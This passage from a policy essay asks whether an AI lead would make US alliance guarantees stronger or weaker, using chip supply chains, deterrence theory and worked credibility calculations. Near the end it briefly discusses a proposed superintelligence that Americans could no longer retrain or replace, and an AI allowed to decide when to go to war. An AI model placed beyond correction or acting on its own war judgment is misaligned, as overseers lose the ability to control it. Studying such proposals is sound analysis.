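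Other allies control earlier steps in the process. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that the Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron and Shin-Etsu supply essential equipment and materials, according to the website Scale Systems. South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them computing. *What China's HBM Catch-Up Should Teach Korea* (Castro and Kim, 2026) warns that this lead is narrowing faster than many in Seoul expected.

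Memory chips show what a rival could gain by taking an ally's industry. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output of computing power could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China's entire usable supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. South Korea's memory factories could remove much of that shortage. An American government that expected computing power to decide the balance of power would have a strong reason to keep China from taking those factories, even if it did not need South Korean troops.

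This interest would not necessarily lead the patron to defend the ally. Chip factories are fragile and need foreign parts and materials, so an invader might capture factories that no longer worked. The patron could also destroy the factories to keep them from the invader. That would protect the patron's lead in AI without protecting the people of Taiwan or South Korea.

A war over Taiwan would hurt both sides' industries, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in the chip supply. This gives China a reason not to attack. But *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that if China stopped relying on Taiwanese manufacturing much sooner than the United States did, a disruption there would leave the United States more vulnerable.

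Allies can help a patron keep its lead by refusing to sell to its rival. The United States cannot keep ASML's best machines out of China without the Dutch government. According to McGuire, the White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, a US treaty ally. An unfriendly government could allow much more of this training. But this help is mainly a reason to stay on good terms with an ally. It becomes a reason to fight only if a rival might take over the ally, or if the ally would stop helping once it lost its protection.

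Data centers also need electricity, and China has more of it than the United States. Miller, an expert quoted in TIME, calls energy the main AI input in which the United States is least competitive. Allies with spare power could host American data centers, and allied customers help pay for American models. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks Beijing supports free Chinese models partly to make other countries dependent on them, so the two powers are competing for these customers. Companies have no comparable alternative to TSMC, but they can build their next data center in another country if one host becomes unfriendly.

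### How fast is chipmaking moving to the United States?

If American factories could replace Taiwan's, the United States would lose much less in an invasion. So far they have replaced only a little of Taiwan's production. In early 2026, after TSMC had begun production in Arizona, Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips was still 62 percent. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* describes one Arizona factory in operation, with unsolved problems in training, permits and supplies.

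In a January 2026 trade agreement, Taiwanese companies committed to invest at least $250 billion in American chipmaking and other technology. TSMC has said that Arizona will eventually have about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity, but even then most would remain in Taiwan. America's interest in Taiwan's factories is therefore likely to last for years, though it is less permanent than an interest in the island's position.

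### Ties that technology cannot replace

AI would do little to change an ally's intrinsic value. Americans would still have relatives in Ireland, Poland and South Korea, and they would still want foreign goods and customers even if AI replaced some imported services. Shared institutions would also be hard to replace. NATO's members, for example, have spent more than 75 years learning to plan and fight together.

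A lead in AI would therefore affect allies unequally. Suppose two allies are each worth 10 to the patron. The first ally's value comes from its troops and bases (6) and from trade and personal ties (4). The second's comes from troops and bases (2), chips (4), and trade and personal ties (4). If AI halves the value of troops and bases but raises the value of chips by half, the first ally's value falls to 7 and the second's rises to 11. If the patron later moves most of its chipmaking home and the second ally's chips are worth only 2, that ally's value also falls to 7.

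Technology cannot remove the value of kinship or shared institutions, but a government can give them less weight. In a 2026 questionnaire, the US government asked its NATO allies about their support for Trump's foreign policy, and that support has little to do with kinship or shared institutions.

### What does Washington want from its allies?

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) counts the country's alliances among its main assets. The administration wants to work with allies to stop any rival from dominating an important region, but it also complains that allies have made Americans pay for their defense and have sometimes drawn the United States into conflicts that matter little to it. The strategy's core interests include helping allies preserve Europe's freedom and security while restoring Europe's "Western identity", an aim closer to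 kinship than to military usefulness.

The Department of War treats allies differently depending on which threats they help with. It calls the contributions of Asian allies vital to deterring China and plans a strong defense along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. In Europe, it expects allies to take the lead against threats that are less severe for Americans, with "critical but more limited" American support. According to New Geopolitics' *U.S. 2026 National Defense Strategy*, the department expects the same in the Middle East and Korea. The United States is therefore taking a smaller role in South Korea's defense just as the country's memory chips become more important to AI.

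Taiwan's case is even less clear. Briefly's *A Bold 2025 National Security Strategy* reports that the White House strategy valued the island for its chips, but more for its location between Northeast and Southeast Asia. Two months later the Department of War left Taiwan out of its own strategy, as Small Wars Journal's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) points out. Taiwan has the factories that matter most to AI, but it has had no defense treaty with the United States since 1980.

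In AI policy, the administration has treated allies mainly as customers and as partners in controlling exports. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed selling them complete packages of American chips, models and software. It also proposed pressing them to adopt American export controls and penalizing those that sold China what American companies were barred from selling. Both aims give the United States reasons to want allies, but neither commits it to defending them.

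### Do American guarantees exceed American interests?

McCallion argued in October 2025 that nuclear weapons make many allies less important to their patron's security, and his argument doesn't depend on AI. Before nuclear weapons, a great power had good reason to fight for its allies, because a rival that conquered them might become strong enough to threaten it too. A country that can destroy any attacker has less to fear from such a rival and so less reason to risk its own existence for an ally.

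Washington also made its most important promises when Western Europe and Japan were in ruins. They can now afford to defend themselves, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and McCallion thinks American protection tempts allies to neglect their armies or provoke their neighbours. He would withdraw first from Europe, where the other NATO members have the means to balance Russia. He expects the United States to keep a significant role in East Asia, but thinks the sea and modern defensive missiles would help local states resist China. He is most doubtful about Taiwan, because he thinks China is plainly more resolved and has gained the local military advantage. In his view, giving up the less important promises would make the rest more believable.

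People who want to keep the alliances also worry about a rival dominating a region, but they would rather prevent it early. The Atlantic Council, a think tank that favors close ties between America and its allies, praised the White House strategy for supporting nuclear deterrence and strong alliances in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. A patron that waited until a rival had taken over most of a region would have to fight without the ports, airfields and armies it has now. The patron would also find it hard to know when to return, since the rival could advance in small steps.

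Allies that can afford to defend themselves may still fail to do so. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites an expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, who warned against relying heavily on allies without deciding what happens if they spend too little. A new nuclear force would take years to build, and an enemy might attack before it was ready. McCallion thinks a few more nuclear powers could make their regions more stable, but each new arsenal would add a possible source of accidents. Nobody can count the wars that the alliances may have prevented, so the savings from leaving are much easier to see than the losses.

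Both sides make good points about the value of allies in general. McCallion would still form alliances to prevent a major imbalance of power among the industrial countries of Europe and Asia, and AI bears most directly on this exception. If computing power decides wars, a Chinese takeover of Taiwan's chip factories could create that imbalance.

James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would matter that much. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AI will not give any country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons or a perfect defense against them. If he is right, a China that controlled TSMC might become richer and better armed, but it still could not safely invade the United States. Losing Taiwan would then do enormous damage to the American economy without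 threatening the country's survival. If he is wrong, the United States would have a reason to protect Taiwan that McCallion does not answer.

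## Could an AI lead make a patron stronger and its guarantees less credible?

A patron with a large lead in AI might need some of its allies less, but it could also defend them at less cost. Needing them less would make its promises harder to believe, while cheaper wars would make them easier to believe. The argument that guarantees would suffer overall has four premises:

1. A large AI lead would make the patron stronger, so that it would lose less in a war over a protégé or be more likely to win.
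2. The same lead would reduce what the patron loses if the protégé falls.
3. Challengers judge a guarantee by the patron's stakes as well as by its strength.
4. The loss of stakes would matter more than the gain in strength.

The evidence is best for the claim that challengers pay attention to stakes. Patrons in past crises fought more readily for neighbours and trading partners, and Americans in the experiment by Kertzer and his colleagues took both stakes and capabilities into account. AI would plausibly strengthen a patron in wars against weak states, but whether it would do so against nuclear powers is disputed. It would reduce the patron's stakes in some allies but not others, since AI can replace an ally's soldiers more easily than its chip factories. Nobody has direct evidence that the loss of stakes would outweigh the gain in strength. The whole argument is inferred from older theories,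 most of them developed to explain nuclear weapons and Cold War alliances.

The closest research concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. Some theorists think a threat has to risk lives or a lot of money before anyone will believe it. Sterbenz and Trager, in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, argue that when only one side has autonomous weapons, some of its threats that risk neither become believable too, because it would lose so little by carrying them out. GovAI's summary of the paper adds that a strong state could then do without tripwires. Where both sides can still do each other heavy damage, the weapons change little, and a state still has to put people at risk to show that it is serious. But Sterbenz and Trager ask whether a strong state can coerce a weaker one, and a state that makes demands for itself doesn't have to persuade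 anyone that it cares about an ally.

### How strong could an AI lead make a patron?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest claim in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors would find its submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues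 more narrowly that AI could cut the cost of developing and making weapons tenfold by the mid-2030s, which could make a disarming nuclear strike realistic.

Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubts this because a disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at nearly the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The target could also add decoys, or move its missile submarines into lakes such as Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy ships cannot follow. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear weapons are simple devices and are not connected to a hackable network. They add that a frightened state could set its arsenal to launch automatically, which would be extremely dangerous but would make it harder for an enemy to strike first without suffering retaliation.

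The doubts seem stronger than the claim when the rival is Russia or China. The attacker would have to be almost certain of success, because one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. The comparison with the Gulf War is much more persuasive when the rival has no nuclear weapons.

Fearon compares a war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side may win even if it cares less about the prize. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear damage. In such a crisis, he thinks, the balance of interests matters at least as much as the balance of conventional forces. Losing interest in an ally would therefore hurt a patron more against a nuclear rival than against a weak one.

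### When does extra strength make up for lower stakes?

We can compare these situations with the critical-risk formula, in which V is what the ally is worth to the patron, p is the chance that fighting saves the ally, and c is the patron's loss from the fighting itself. In the invented cases below, the challenger gains 10 if the patron gives way, and the challenger's loss from war already accounts for the chance that it captures the ally.

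| Situation | V | p | c | Challenger's net loss from war | Highest risk of war the patron accepts | Highest risk the challenger accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI lead | 10 | 0.5 | 95 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| Large lead, ally worth as much as before | 10 | 0.9 | 59 | 190 | 16.7% | 5% |
| Large lead, ally worth half as much | 5 | 0.9 | 59 | 190 | 8.4% | 5% |
| Rival can still retaliate, ally worth half as much | 5 | 0.6 | 90 | 95 | 5.4% | 9.5% |

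If the ally keeps its value to the patron, a large AI lead makes the guarantee more credible, because the patron will accept more risk than before and the challenger will accept less.

If the lead also halves the ally's value, the patron's limit falls to 8.4 percent, so the patron is less resolved than it was without the lead. The ally is still safer than before, because war has become so much worse for the challenger that the challenger's limit has dropped to 5 percent. The two sides were level before, and now the patron has an advantage. The ally's value would have to fall to about 3 before the patron lost it.

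The guarantee weakens when the rival can still retaliate. The lead then improves the patron's chances on the battlefield only a little and hardly reduces its losses, because most of those losses would come from nuclear weapons. The patron will now accept a risk of 5.4 percent and the challenger 9.5 percent. A challenger that knew this would expect the patron to give way first. A small loss of interest in the ally can be enough to cause this. If the ally were still worth 10 to the patron, the patron would accept a risk of 10.6 percent, slightly more than the challenger, but it would lose that advantage once the ally's value fell below about 8.9.

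In the formula, the patron's losses from fighting would have to fall by almost half to make up for halving the ally's value. With V at 5 and p at 0.9, c would have to drop from 95 to 49.5 to restore the patron's original limit of 10 percent. Drones and better targeting might reduce losses that much in a war against a weak state, but probably not in one against a country whose missiles could still reach the patron's cities.

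If c fell below 4.5, the patron would rather fight than give up an ally worth 5, whatever the chance of war. So the argument that AI weakens guarantees doesn't get steadily stronger as the lead grows. It is most convincing when the lead can replace allied soldiers and bases but cannot protect the patron's own cities.

These figures describe what each side would actually accept, but a challenger may misjudge them. If an ally is worth 5 to a patron with a large lead but the challenger thinks it is worth only 2.5, the challenger would put the patron's limit at 4.2 percent. That is below the challenger's own limit of 5 percent, so it might start a crisis that it would lose. A government that publicly tells its allies they are a burden makes this mistake more likely.

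### More ways to respond

The formula gives the patron two choices, to concede or stand firm. A patron with advanced AI would have many more. It could send drones, disable the challenger's networks, or give the protégé targeting information and let it do the fighting. Schelling warned that extra options can be a problem for a state that wants others to believe it has no choice. Several of these options would let a patron say it had responded without defending its protégé.

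Machines also make poor tripwires, because a government can lose them without much outcry. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. American forces reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. If a patron replaced its garrison in an allied country with machines, a challenger could destroy them and reasonably hope for a similarly mild response.

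But a patron with cheap unmanned forces could also respond to small provocations that it now ignores. At Scarborough Shoal in 2012, for example, an unmanned American fleet could have stayed as long as the Chinese ships did without endangering any sailors. More options probably help against a challenger that advances in small steps, but they probably hurt against one that is considering an invasion, because the protégé then needs the patron to have as few excuses as possible.

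### Which promises would a challenger test?

Fearon argues that challengers facing a strong patron look for protégés it may not care about. If he is right, an AI lead could make such protégés easier to find by widening the differences in how much the patron cares about each ally.

In the previous section's example, an AI lead left the ally that mainly supplied troops and bases worth 7 to the patron and the ally that made chips worth 11. Suppose the challenger can still retaliate, with the same odds and losses as in the last row of the table. The patron would then accept a 7.5 percent risk to defend the first ally and an 11.7 percent risk to defend the chipmaker, while the challenger would accept 9.5 percent. The patron's guarantee would therefore hold for the chipmaker but fail for the other ally, even though the patron's forces were equally strong in both places.

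Small or remote territories would be even more exposed. Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States could not credibly threaten Russia with nuclear weapons over Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low. They also doubt that the United States, if it lost the AI race, could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon expects that the first countries to use advanced AI in battle will be able to seize marginal territory, or stop others from seizing it, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. On balance, he thinks better surveillance and targeting would favor defenders, since an attacker has to cross open ground. If he is right, a patron could protect many of these places by arming the people who live there, even if nobody expected the patron to go to war for them.

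A stronger patron might also come to care about more places. Before 1941 the United States had no treaty obligation to defend any country in Europe, but by 1955 it had promised to defend dozens of countries. Its power had grown greatly by then, but it also had a new enemy. Goldstein and Salib predict that a country with far better AI might start many more proxy wars, because it could expect to win them without threatening any rival's survival. If interests grow with power, V might rise and the argument's second premise would be wrong.

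This would do little to reassure existing allies, however. A patron that fights more wars may have fewer forces for the countries it has already promised to defend, and it may pursue new ambitions at their expense. The United States has threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026) lists this threat among the things that have damaged American credibility.

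### What would the allies do?

Some allies are already preparing for a weaker guarantee. ChinaTalk's *Will everyone get nukes* reports that Poland and South Korea have begun discussing how to hedge against losing American nuclear protection. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a paper from an Estonian think tank, argues that European countries must be able to use AI in defense, including advanced models, without the United States. These doubts have mostly political causes, so they are not evidence that AI has already weakened the guarantees. Besides the threat to Greenland, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists mentions American attacks on the European Union and the shift of American attention to Asia, which suggested that Washington had less at stake in Europe.

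A better-armed ally is harder to conquer, but its weapons may do little to strengthen the patron's resolve. In the case where the rival can still retaliate, raising the chance of saving the ally from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise the patron's limit only from 5.4 to 5.5 percent. The ally's weapons would mainly deter the rival directly. The patron might also see them as a reason to leave, since a country that can defend itself needs less help.

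An ally could also threaten to change sides. An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to make themselves useful to the United States while it still needs them against China. It advises them to demand access to America's best models in return, and to be prepared to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refuses. The threat would remind the patron of what a rival could gain from the ally, which should raise V. But it is hardly believable from a country that wants protection against China. Taiwan cannot use it at all. The Netherlands could, though an American government might conclude that such an ally was not worth defending.

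Loyalty to a patron is also a gamble. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for a middle power's decision to join one superpower and hope that it wins the race to superintelligence. Even if that superpower won without a major war or losing control of its AI, the ally would have no recourse against it. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) proposes that such countries develop enough AI of their own to pursue their national interests. It also warns that a junior partner aligned with a superpower is betting that the superpower will remain willing and able to provide access to AI over the long term. A protégé makes the same bet about its defense, where it would have much more to lose.

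### Why a rival must also believe in the patron's restraint

A very strong patron may have trouble convincing a challenger that it will leave the challenger alone if the challenger backs down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make countries unsure of the balance of power and afraid that it was shifting against them. Even a mistaken fear can be dangerous. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, so a rival might attack early to prevent a disarming strike that the patron could not actually carry out.

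Under the formula, such fear would raise the risk of war that a challenger accepts. The challenger facing a large lead would accept a 5 percent risk, assuming that backing down left it no worse off than before the crisis. If it instead expected the patron to make further demands, so that backing down would leave it 10 worse off, it would have twice as much to lose by backing down, and its limit would double to 10 percent. That is above the 8.4 percent that the patron would accept for an ally worth 5. The patron would have lost its advantage because it looked too threatening, even though its weapons and the ally's value to it had not changed.

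A rival that wanted to stop a patron's AI lead might also have a new reason to attack an ally. If American AI depended on Taiwanese factories, an invasion that wrecked them would slow the United States down, even if China gained nothing it could use. Both countries would have more at stake in Taiwan, which would make the American guarantee more believable but also more likely to be tested.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead to threaten their survival. They see two main difficulties: a government's current behavior may reveal little about what it would do with overwhelming power, and its leaders may be replaced or change their minds. In their model, spending a lot of money to look peaceful would not help, because an aggressive government would spend it too, having even more to gain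 than a peaceful one from preventing an early attack by rivals. A penalty for breaking the promise could work only if it exceeded the gains from domination, which might be enormous.

Their conclusion is less bleak if rivals doubt that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries. Modest reassurance could then be enough to avert a preventive war. They suggest combining diplomacy, limits on what AI systems will agree to do, and more congressional control over the use of force.

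Several of these measures would make it harder to defend an ally. If Congress had to be consulted before any use of force, Beijing might feel safer from an American first strike, but it might also expect American help for Taiwan to arrive too late. Active shields, Patell and Guest's term for weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, have the same problem. A shield that responded only to attacks on the United States would be useless to an ally, but one that also responded to attacks on allies would worry the rival more, because Washington could start a war and claim to be defending an ally. Patell and Guest note that the United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as the defense of another country.

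Limits on where a weapon can operate look more compatible with a guarantee. Patell and Guest think such limits would be easier to agree on and verify than a general ban on first strikes, because a weapon only has to detect its location. Drones that shut down at the Chinese coast could sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait but could not attack Beijing. The patron would give up some of its ability to punish the challenger so that its threat frightened the challenger less. It would also have to show that it had no weapons without the limit, and today it has such weapons.

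Promising to leave the rival's nuclear weapons alone creates a similar conflict. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a verified promise not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. They note that this would also benefit countries under another state's nuclear umbrella. If China took the lead in AI, for example, such a promise from Beijing would help preserve the American umbrella over Japan. If the United States led, the same promise would calm China but leave American cities exposed, and lower stakes damage a guarantee most when the patron's cities are exposed.

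### Could a patron use AI to bind itself to an ally?

A patron could try to replace lost stakes with new ones. When the rival can still retaliate, the patron would match the challenger's limit if it stood to lose about 4 by abandoning the ally, on top of the 5 the ally is then worth. Proposals for using AI to create such a loss are mostly untried. Many were designed to guarantee access to AI or to restrain a superpower, and few deal with an obligation to defend anyone.

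The simplest is to put some of the patron's computing power in the ally's territory. Forethought recommends that middle powers build data centers for American companies in return for guaranteed access to the best models. Patell and Guest suggest a version for reassuring rivals, in which the United States keeps a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and uses them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An ally could hold chips on similar terms and confiscate them if the patron failed to defend it.

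Data centers in an allied country are a weak reason for a patron to fight, however. The challenger might destroy them in the first hours of a war or capture them along with the ally, so the patron could lose them even if it fought. The patron could also move its most important work home when a crisis began. In the longer term, Patell and Guest argue, a quantity of resources that seems huge today might be trivial to a country made rich by powerful AI. Companies also choose sites for electricity and money, which are not always found in allied countries. One of the largest American-backed projects is under construction in Abu Dhabi, though the United States has no treaty obligation to defend the United Arab Emirates.

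Joint military systems would tie the two countries' forces together more closely. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO personnel built and deployed AI agents in a November 2026 exercise with help from OpenAI, which had given the alliance access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI. This makes NATO more capable, but mainly makes the allies dependent on an American company. For joint systems to make abandoning the allies harmful to the United States, American forces would have to depend on something the allies controlled, such as radar data that American missile defenses could not get elsewhere. But the Pentagon would have good military reasons to avoid relying on a single foreign source, and every substitute it built would make American forces less dependent on the allies.

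Aarne and Petrie describe hardware that could make some promises harder to withdraw. Each AI chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that checks what the chip is doing and can stop it from running. A patron could then share a model that the ally could use privately but not copy, and that the patron could not take back. An ally that kept its AI after the patron left would at least be better able to defend itself. Groups of states could also hold a mutual veto, with each group able to disable much of the others' computing power by withholding a license.

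With a veto of this kind, an ally could punish a patron for abandoning it. But a patron might never agree to one, because it would give a smaller country the power to cripple the patron's economy and armed forces, and the challenger could try to steal that power or bully the ally into using it. The technology may still take several years to develop, and a veto would work only if the patron had no large secret stock of ordinary chips.

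Forethought also discusses a cruder arrangement, in which allies could destroy American data centers if Washington cut off their access to AI. This threat has the weakness that Schelling saw in the threat of massive retaliation. An ally losing a war would gain nothing by attacking the one country that might still help it.

A patron could also build its promise into an AI. Forethought imagines a superintelligence that refuses to help the United States crush middle powers, and admits that this would be truly binding only if Americans permanently gave up their ability to retrain or replace it. Such an AI would protect allies from their patron, but it would have no duty to protect them from anyone else. To make it defend them automatically, the patron would have to let it decide when to go to war. A challenger might well believe that threat, but a false alarm could then start a war.

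A group of allies could instead share control over a deterrent. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) compares voting rules for such a group in a mathematical model and finds that giving one country sole control produces the worst results. No group of states currently owns nuclear weapons jointly and shares command over them, so no real case supports the finding. Voting may help members judge whether a threat is real, but it does not give them a reason to fight for each other. If the rule requires many votes, a challenger needs to frighten only a few governments to block a response.

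Any of these ties would be easier to create before the patron had a decisive lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that rivals might agree to share power while neither knows who will win, because a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources may be worth more to a country than a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share. Allies similarly lose leverage as the patron needs them less. Those that make chips or chipmaking equipment are best placed to demand terms now, but their industries already give Washington a reason to protect them. An ally that contributes mainly soldiers and bases would need a binding promise more but has less to bargain with.
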